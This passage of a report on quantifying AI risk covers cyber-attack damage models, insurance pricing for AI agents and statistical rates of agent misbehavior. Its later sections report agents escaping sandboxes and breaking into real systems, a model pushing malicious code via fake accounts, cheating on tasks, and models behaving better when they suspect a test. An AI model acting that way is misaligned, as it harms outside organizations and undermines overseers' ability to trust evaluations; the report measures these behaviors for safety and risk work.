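The method has six steps. The analyst first chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps a few that are realistic and in which AI is likely to matter. The second step breaks each scenario into four factors:

Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

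Multiplying the first two factors gives what FAIR calls threat event frequency. Murray and colleagues separate them because AI could draw more people into crime, let each criminal work faster, or both. They calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, such as breaking in and moving through the network.

The third step is to estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using incident reports, case studies and expert advice. To test whether reviewers would notice bad estimates, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the expert read the estimates carefully, but planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

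The fourth step requires a measure of an AI system's capability. The cyber models use two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

In the fifth step, experts link the benchmarks to the four factors. They consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve it and all easier tasks but usually failed at harder ones. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They can revise their answers after discussing them with each other. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates into a range for the yearly damage.

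The table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiple | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 15% |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $45 million | 4.5 | 100% |

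No factor more than doubles, but the damage rises 4.5-fold. The last column shows the logarithm of each factor's multiple divided by the logarithm of 4.5, which is how Murray and colleagues work out which factors matter most.

### Nine cyber scenarios

The nine scenarios use a RAND Corporation scale that runs from OC1 (amateur efforts by hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). The last column compares the estimated damage if attackers had the best AI of October 2025 with the estimate if they had no AI.

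| Attackers | Attack | Estimated damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher (largest increase) |
| OC2 | Data theft using purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding websites with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
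| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

No single factor explains the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important one. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every benchmark task.

The two decreases probably come from how Murray and colleagues made the estimates. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so they used their nine human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the rest, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. Its responses suggested that the AI of the time might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers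 the average, so the estimated damage could fall even if AI made no difference.

Murray and colleagues could compare simulated experts with human experts on the small-firm scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. In the full model, the humans' estimate of the increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

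The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the value for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the earlier figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

AI has also improved greatly since October 2025. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The estimates for an AI that solves every task are therefore probably a better guide to the present than the ones in the table, but the human experts also disagreed most about quantities when estimating for that AI.

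### When success attracts attackers

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores any covariance between the number of attackers and their chance of success. The adaptive attacker problem also arises here, because more people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to work.

Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, 100 attackers will each make one attempt with a 5% chance of success. If it helps a lot, 300 attackers will each make one attempt with a 15% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is the average of 5 and 45, which is 25. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success underestimates this, giving 200 × 10% = 20.

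The method captures some of this link. Experts estimate both factors for the same level of AI, so they can raise both as AI improves. Each trial of the simulation also takes all its values from one expert, so if an expert expects both more attackers and more success, both factors will be higher in that expert's trials. But among trials from the same expert at the same level of AI, those with a higher chance of success don't have more attackers.

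The omission matters most when someone uses the model to choose a defense, which is one of its intended uses. Some attackers might give up when defenses improve, and others might use AI to try more often. But the model, like a FAIR spreadsheet, keeps the number of attackers and their attempts the same unless the analyst changes them by hand.

The models also treat scenarios separately, so they don't track attackers who move between them. If AI lets a ransomware gang switch from small firms to large ones, the model for large firms should gain an attacker and the model for small firms should lose one, but the method doesn't require the two estimates to be consistent. Murray and colleagues also left out new defenses, including those that use AI, because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

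When AI makes a wholly new kind of attack possible, the analyst has to estimate directly how many people will try it. If hobbyists have never sabotaged a uranium plant, for example, the number without AI is zero, and multiplying zero can't show how many will try with AI.

### Rare disasters and missing evidence

Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably understates the danger from rare, very costly attacks, and they recommend modeling those attacks separately. The experts' ranges reflect their uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. If one successful attack in 1,000 costs $1 billion, it adds $1 million to the average damage per attack, four times the $250,000 in the invented example. An expert picturing a typical attack could easily leave that $1 million out of the estimate.

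The results are also hard to check because few records link losses to the use of AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that analysts review a model if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly losses don't change. This test can catch large errors but not moderate ones. In the ransomware counts for 2025, a tenfold effect would have been hard to miss, but a 30% effect would have been impossible to separate from other changes. AI also improves while researchers collect data, so they can't easily tell which level of AI capability caused a change.

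Murray and colleagues therefore plan to publish predictions before researchers run uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. The results would test the estimated chance of success but not the estimated number of attackers, because volunteers attempt the task when the researchers ask them to.

Collections of AI incidents don't yet provide that number either. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) sorted 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 into categories that analysts could use in FAIR-style simulations. Misuse made up 61% of the incidents. This is a share of reported incidents. To convert it into a rate, analysts would need to know how many incidents went unreported and how many people had the chance to misuse AI.

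### A simpler formula with wider bands

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use fewer factors in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Murray and colleagues quote their formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability is misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if it is misused)

For example, if there is a 50% chance that an AI system can help someone make a certain weapon, a 10% chance that anyone would then misuse it, and a 2% chance that the misuse would cause harm, multiplying the three gives the scenario a probability of 0.1%. Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude, so the analyst doesn't have to defend an exact figure.

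The first factor is useful for AI systems that don't exist yet or that nobody has fully tested. The second factor covers the attacker's decision, much as the probability of action does in FAIR, and is just as hard to estimate. An attacker who watches the safeguards can change this second factor, and the formula doesn't show how.

The formula gives a probability rather than a rate, so it works better for rare disasters than for common crimes. Somebody will almost certainly use AI for phishing this year, so a defender would want to know how many times it will happen and how much it will cost. The defender can estimate both with SaferAI's four factors.

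Broad bands reflect the analyst's ignorance better than exact figures do, but the uncertainty grows when factors are multiplied. If an analyst can place each of the three factors only within a tenfold range, and the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, nine results in ten will fall within a range about 46-fold wide. An estimate that uncertain could show that one danger is far greater than another, but it would seldom show whether a new safeguard had halved the risk.

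### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers also need rates for harm from AI products, and much of this harm involves no attacker. In 2022, Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. Companies now also let AI agents do tasks such as moving funds or changing software with little supervision, so a mistake can cost much more than a refund.

According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 was in older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this kind of unintended coverage "silent". For example, an insurer might have to pay for an AI agent's bad advice under a professional liability policy, even though nobody considered AI when setting the premium.

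Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, issued clauses that have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms by July 2026, when Trout and colleagues published their report.

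A few specialists sell cover that names AI, either as an addition to another policy or on its own. Standalone policies cover losses from false AI statements, data leaks, copyright infringement and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much, and that insurers could provide it by 2030 if they share data and standards.

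Even this broader cover would leave out some losses. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. Gen Re's poisoned coding assistant is an example. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now. But an insurer often can't tell whether the model or the customer's setup caused a loss unless the customer has kept detailed logs.

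### Tests in place of claims

Insurers usually expand a new kind of cover as they collect claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents because the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. They propose pricing from tests of the customer's current system instead:

Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin)

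Severity is the cost of a failure. An insurer can estimate it from similar human mistakes and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. Probability comes from tests under realistic conditions, and exposure is how much the customer uses AI. The fourth factor adjusts for the system's design and safeguards, the fifth adjusts for the customer's industry, and the last adds a charge for failures that affect many customers at once.

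Suppose an agent handles a million requests a year and makes a harmful mistake in 2 of 10,000 test requests. The insurer expects 200 mistakes a year. At $500 each, they would cost $100,000. If the three adjustments are 0.8, 1.5 and 1.2, and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is $160,000. But two mistakes provide little evidence of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the measured rate to 3.6 times as high. That range would put the premium between about $19,000 and $580,000.

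The insurer can narrow this range by running more tests. Cyber insurers don't have this advantage, because they can't repeat a year to see how many gangs would attack. But more tests won't correct the estimate if the test requests differ from customers' requests.

The formula is also less suited to deliberate misuse. Red teaming can show that an attacker could get an agent to send money to the wrong account, but not how many attackers will try. A later attacker may also find something worse than the testers did. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, and say that insurance can't replace law enforcement. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, maintains a standard for testing AI agents and would benefit if insurers adopted this approach.

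Charging by use makes sense because exposure is changing quickly. The company's index of AI incidents grew by roughly 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of AI use grew by roughly 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents quadrupled and use grew about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. An insurer charging a fixed price per company would have seen claims rise even as each use became safer. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incidents. Some of the fall could also reflect reporters losing interest in minor AI mistakes.

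### Pricing what an agent did

In a second proposal, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that an insurer can't price a model by its name, because the same agent may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. They price each episode (one task an agent performs for one customer) together with its trace (the log of the agent's actions).

A program first sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly the agent would be responsible for the result. The score for reversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. The program then combines the scores with the customer's circumstances to estimate the chance p of a loss and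 its size S:

Expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × the average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here, v is how far the loss can be traced to the agent, ρ is the share of the loss the customer keeps, D is the deductible, and C is the limit. Suppose an agent that edits a live database has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, v is 0.9 and ρ is 10%. With a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $810.

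Xu and colleagues compared pricing methods in 25,000 simulated episodes. When every customer of the same product was charged the same price, the average error was $17,700 per episode. Pricing from the traces cut it to $569. With a single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and financial firms were subsidized by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then left, and the price rose for those who stayed.

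The $569 makes the method look more accurate than it is. No insurer has enough claims from AI agents to supply the true losses, so Xu and colleagues calculated those losses with rules that use the same customer details and traces as the price. On 5,000 real recordings of agents doing programming tasks, the risk score was higher for a failed task than for a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels the rules produced. This supports the reasoning behind the rules, but Xu and colleagues say it doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, which they based on public incidents.

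The method can also be used to decide when a human should check an agent's work before the agent does something irreversible. In tests on 1,000 real recordings, this reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It required checking 18.8% of the episodes, while a panel of AI reviewers had to check 51.3% to achieve the same reduction. The losses and the benefit of each check were again assumed, so the test shows which episodes the method would select but not how much money the checks would save.

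Better prices alone did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. Adding a large surcharge for extreme losses meant that premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 79.8% of cases, up from 4.5%, but fewer customers bought insurance.

Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, because an insurer needs many comparable records. They exclude agents that set new goals for themselves. Even for a defined job, a trace records only what the agent did under past conditions. If a criminal finds a message that tricks a payment agent into sending money abroad, an insurer can't estimate from thousands of harmless traces how often criminals will send it.

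### Could insurance make AI safer?

Some people want insurers to help regulate companies as well as pay for harm. Premiums that depend on safety may push companies to take more care, but insurance also weakens their reason to be careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the first effect outweighs the second. Supporters of regulation by insurance cite insurers that enforced safety codes, inspected their customers and paid for research, while critics cite insurers that undercharged to win customers or encouraged them to fill in checklists and hide information.

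Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) side with the critics in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Based on the record of cyber insurers, they argue that insurers will struggle to price a particular company's AI risk. If insurers can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they can't reward the careful ones with lower premiums.

The history of cyber insurance gives this argument considerable support. Insurers named and grouped security controls so differently that researchers couldn't compare their discounts, and some set prices without any claims data. Trout and colleagues add that customers often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly. They propose testing AI systems directly and repeatedly, which would help with reliability but less with misuse, because an insurer would also need to know how strongly each company attracts attackers.

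Supporters can reply that even a rough price may discourage companies from using AI too much. Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do, and Trout notes that insurers often find the care harder to assess than the amount.

Suppose each task an AI agent performs causes an average of 1 cent of harm at a careful company and 5 cents at a careless one. An insurer that can't tell the companies apart charges both 3 cents per task. Neither company saves money by becoming more careful, but both now have a reason to drop tasks worth less than 3 cents to them. The careless company drops many tasks that did more harm than good, but keeps those worth between 3 and 5 cents. The careful company also drops tasks worth between 1 and 3 cents, which did more good than harm.

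This works only if the premium rises with use, and a premium based on revenue barely rises with it. The average price also has to be roughly right, but competition could push it down regardless of the risk, as it has in cyber insurance since 2023.

Rough prices would have no effect on the largest harms if insurers exclude those harms from their policies. Trout argues that insurance could do the most good by covering catastrophic accidents, because customers and competitors put less pressure on companies to prevent them. He doubts this will happen by default, and proposes that governments require the major AI developers to buy such cover, ideally from a specialized insurer that the developers own together.

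Nuclear power is the model for insuring AI developers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a body that inspects plants and shares incident data, and their joint insurer gave discounts to safer plants. Serious incidents then declined sharply, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer with only a few AI developers as customers would likewise have to rely on inspections, because it would have too few claims to notice a change in how often they occur. Unlike reactor accidents, though, AI misuse involves people who look for gaps in an inspection.

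## Can deliberate misbehavior by an AI system be given a rate?

AI systems can also cause harm when nobody is misusing them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models did this on their own during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

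Deliberate misbehavior is when an AI system breaks its instructions or limits in pursuit of some goal, rather than through random error. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, quotes an independent investigation which found that OpenAI's agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". An analyst can estimate a rate without settling whether an AI system can want anything, because the rate describes only how often the system breaks its limits when it has the chance. The 1979 estimate of check fraud similarly covered a whole workforce without explaining any one employee's behavior.

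### FAIR's factors for an AI agent

An AI agent is more like an insider than a burglar because its operator has already given it access. Contact therefore becomes an opportunity, a task in which the agent could break its limits to get something done. The probability of action becomes the agent's propensity, the chance that it attempts the misbehavior when it has the opportunity. Susceptibility becomes the chance that the safeguards fail to stop the attempt.

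Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, and 2% of the tasks offer an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password left in a file.

| FAIR factor | Equivalent for an AI agent | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | Opportunities per year | 20,000 |
| Probability of action | Propensity | 0.5% |
| Threat event frequency | Attempts per year | 100 |
| Susceptibility | Chance that safeguards fail | 10% |
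| Loss event frequency | Successful acts per year | 10 |

The company can reduce opportunities by removing stray passwords and reduce susceptibility with a better sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. But the factors may affect each other, as they do with human attackers. An agent that finds one route blocked may try others, so a better sandbox could lead to more attempts.

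The rate also depends on which tasks count as opportunities. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on ordinary tasks and on versions of the same tasks with an added hazard. The agents wrote data across a boundary in 0.5% of ordinary runs and in 24.5% of runs with a boundary hazard. The same agents would have an overall rate of about 0.7% if 1% of a company's tasks carried that hazard, and 5.3% if 20% did.

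Some of those writes were probably careless rather than deliberate. Bouke likewise counts any action aimed at something outside the agent's permitted scope, whatever the reason. Most published rates therefore mix deliberate acts with mistakes. They also leave out misbehavior that stays within the agent's permissions, such as doing a permitted task badly on purpose.

### Attempts and successes

Bouke splits the chance that an agent escapes its limits on a given attempt, e, into two parts:

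e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. These correspond to propensity and susceptibility. The multiplication is exact because b is the chance of success for the attempts the agent actually makes, in the circumstances where it makes them. That avoids the error of multiplying averages when only the most skilled attackers act. But Bouke warns that a isn't a fixed trait of the agent, because it depends on what the environment offers and on whether earlier attempts failed.

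Two studies in Bouke's review show why it matters to separate attempts from successes. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, agents made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but succeeded in only 3 (12%). The agents in the second study tried more often, but they would seem better behaved to anyone who saw only the success rates.

Reducing how often agents try to overstep can matter as much as strengthening the barriers that stop them. In the Missing Boundary study, which Bouke also reviews, agents went outside their scope in 62% of high-risk runs after the limits on their authority were weakened. When the researchers restored the original limits, the rate fell to zero. The tools for overstepping still worked, so the whole improvement came from fewer attempts.

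Reports of real incidents seldom allow this kind of analysis. Bouke collected 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of them the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope, and in 19 the agent had an open route to the internet. An attempt that a sandbox blocks rarely becomes a reported incident, so the collection would contain mostly weak sandboxes even if they were uncommon. The counts therefore don't show that weak sandboxes are the main problem. Nobody can calculate a or b from the reports either, because they don't include the number of failed attempts.

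### Why a rate at one step limit isn't a rate per attempt

Most tests of AI agents report the share of runs in which the agent misbehaved before reaching a limit on its steps. That share depends on how soon the run ends for other reasons. In Bouke's model, each attempt can end the run in one of three ways: the agent finishes the task (with probability s), stops safely or asks a human for help (g), or escapes its limits (e). Otherwise it tries again, up to a limit of K attempts. If these chances stay constant and h = s + g + e, then

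Chance of escape within K attempts = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose a test allows ten attempts, and two agents each escape in about 9% of runs. Neither stops to ask for help. One works slowly, and the other usually finishes within a few attempts.

| | Slow agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape on each attempt | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of finishing on each attempt | 1% | 30% |
| Chance of escape within 10 attempts | 9% | 9% |
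| Chance of escape within 100 attempts | 43% | 9% |

The quick agent is three times as likely to escape on each attempt, but it makes few attempts. A company that accepts a 10% chance of escape per task could let the quick agent run without a limit, but should stop the slow agent after 11 attempts. The company can't tell which agent it has from the test result of 9%.

The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. An agent that can't finish its task will keep going until it escapes, stops, or runs out of attempts. With unlimited attempts, a 1% chance of escaping on each one, and no chance of stopping, it would be certain to escape eventually. A 3% chance of stopping on each attempt would lower its chance of ever escaping to 25%.

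OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident fits this pattern. Its agents had improvised a message board, which was itself outside their permitted scope. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Agents probably made many more attempts at the tasks they couldn't solve, so the figure doesn't mean that each attempt was 47 times as risky.

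Giving agents a way to stop seems to reduce misbehavior. When researchers let GPT-5 flag contradictory programming tasks for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The option also has to work. In a January 2026 incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error made the command fail, and the model "attempted to give up seven more times". An ordinary incident count would include this as an escape and omit the attempts to stop.

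Bouke also examined 102 published evaluations. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, 79 didn't distinguish running out of attempts from failing, and none published everything the model requires. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. Even with better records, the formula would need adjusting for agents that learn from failed attempts or act differently as they near the limit.

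### What researchers have measured

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that makes misbehavior easy by giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means little, because even with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 percentage points.

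The choice of which event to count matters as much here as it does when security staff count phishing emails. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. A model's propensities therefore depend on its instructions and surroundings.

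In a July 2026 hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 misbehaved more often than AISI expected. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026).

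If the 43 runs were independent, the estimated rate for this test would be between about 10% and 36%. The runs are much weaker evidence about other tasks. Bouke notes that in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed, which is when escapes are most likely.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. That search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious.

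| Events | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files | Scenarios in a weakened sandbox | 39% |
| Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions | 43 runs of AISI's test | 21% |
| Claude models broke into real systems (first search) | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Claude models broke into real systems (wider search) | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

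The highest and lowest rates in the table differ by a factor of nearly 50 million, but they don't contradict each other. In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude had no chance to break into a real company. All four break-ins happened in tests built by one partner, where the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, but an error then connected it to the internet. The number of runs with that error would be a far better denominator than either total in the table. The count of events could also be too low, because Anthropic relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged.

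### Predicting which models misbehave

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict misbehavior from shorter and cheaper tests. They used 29 kinds of task to score 13 models on misaligned motives, capability to do harm, and ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores together, reasoning that a model needs all three to be dangerous. They then ran each model through 400 longer simulated cases and counted a failure when the agent achieved a harmful objective without a monitoring program detecting it.

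The combined score correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95. When Huang and colleagues also tried to predict which scenarios each model would fail, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

This is good evidence that short tests can help to rank models. It doesn't give a rate, because the correlation would be the same if every model failed a tenth as often. Also, some of the cases don't measure deliberate misbehavior. In one published example, the system prompt describes copying a dangerous program to a hidden folder before deleting the original, so an agent that does this is following a harmful instruction. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

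### No misbehavior in 1,000 tests

A developer may run many tests and see no misbehavior. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For any large number of clean tests n, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding there is no risk.

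| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Acts this allows in a million opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

An AI agent can quickly have a million opportunities to misbehave, so 1,000 tests without misbehavior give little reassurance about an act that would be serious even once. The tests can't show that the true rate is zero, although it may be.

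The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 20 scenarios with 50 small variations each, and whether the agent misbehaves depends only on the scenario. The developer then has 20 independent results, and the upper bound is 14%.

A developer may also fail to recognize a new kind of misbehavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that reviewers will notice a new kind if it appears at least ten times in the sample, then calculates how common a new kind could be and still go unnoticed. If a developer simulates 100,000 conversations and allows for up to ten new kinds, it can be 95% sure of noticing all of them only if each occurs in at least about 1 in 5,000 conversations. Reviewers could miss anything rarer, so there could be up to 200 acts of each kind in a million conversations, compared with the 30 that the rule of three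 would have suggested.

The kinds of failure seen only once hint at how many remain unseen. If 3,000 sessions contain 30 kinds of failure seen only once, the chance that the next session has a new kind is roughly 30/3,000, or 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests upper bounds on this chance, including one based on the number of kinds seen once, by sampling from 4,961 recorded sessions whose failures are already known.

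Researchers can also estimate how often rare misbehavior happens without running millions of tests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a distribution in which the misbehavior is common, then weighting each sample by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the samples show the misbehavior, and each of those was 500,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate is one in a million. This rate applies only to a fixed input, so someone still has to think of the inputs that will matter in real use.

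### When the model suspects a test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) warned that models had become more likely to tell the two apart. By December, AISI had found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

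Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in 960 of 1,000 tests, and none of the 1,000 finds misbehavior, only the other 40 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its rate of misbehavior at those times rises from 0.3% to about 7.2%, or 72,000 acts in a million opportunities. If it suspected a test every time, the tests would put no upper bound on that rate.

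This is a pessimistic case. A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting any differently. It might also suspect a test just as often in real use, and then the original 0.3% bound would still hold, because its suspicion would restrain it there too. The developer therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test both during testing and in real use.

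Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial environment and took only a few days, so it shows that a large effect is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

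Anthropic's audit suggests that the effect isn't confined to one environment. Reviewers who could examine Mythos 5.2's internal states judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

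AISI researchers recreated their July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. A model that treats everything as a simulation may misbehave more in tests than it would if it believed the consequences were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) still recommends counting such behavior as evidence of misalignment. Mythos 5 had attacked real people in the original incident, and in the simulations it often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

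This makes the fall from 39% to 3.1% hard to interpret. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to respect its limits, or the newer model may be better at recognizing a weakened sandbox as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains why newer models behave better. More tests of the same kind can't settle the question, just as a defender can't measure a patient attacker's success rate by testing the defenses on random days.

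### Many copies, one disposition

In some ways, misbehavior by AI is easier to measure than cybercrime. A developer's logs can record the opportunities an agent passed up, whereas a firm never learns how many criminals looked at its network and moved on. The developer can also run the same model on the same task a thousand times, add a safeguard, and run it again. This would show how the safeguard affects both attempts and successes. A FAIR analyst usually has to guess these effects, because a firm can't rerun the past year with different defenses.

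A thousand runs of one model are evidence about only that model. An insurer can pool 10,000 customers because most of their losses are independent, whereas copies of a model share whatever flaws it has. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 99% chance that a new model will never misbehave in real use, and a 1% chance that it will misbehave at 10% of opportunities. The average rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 acts in a million opportunities. The actual number will be either zero or about 100,000, and using more copies won't bring the actual rate closer to the average.

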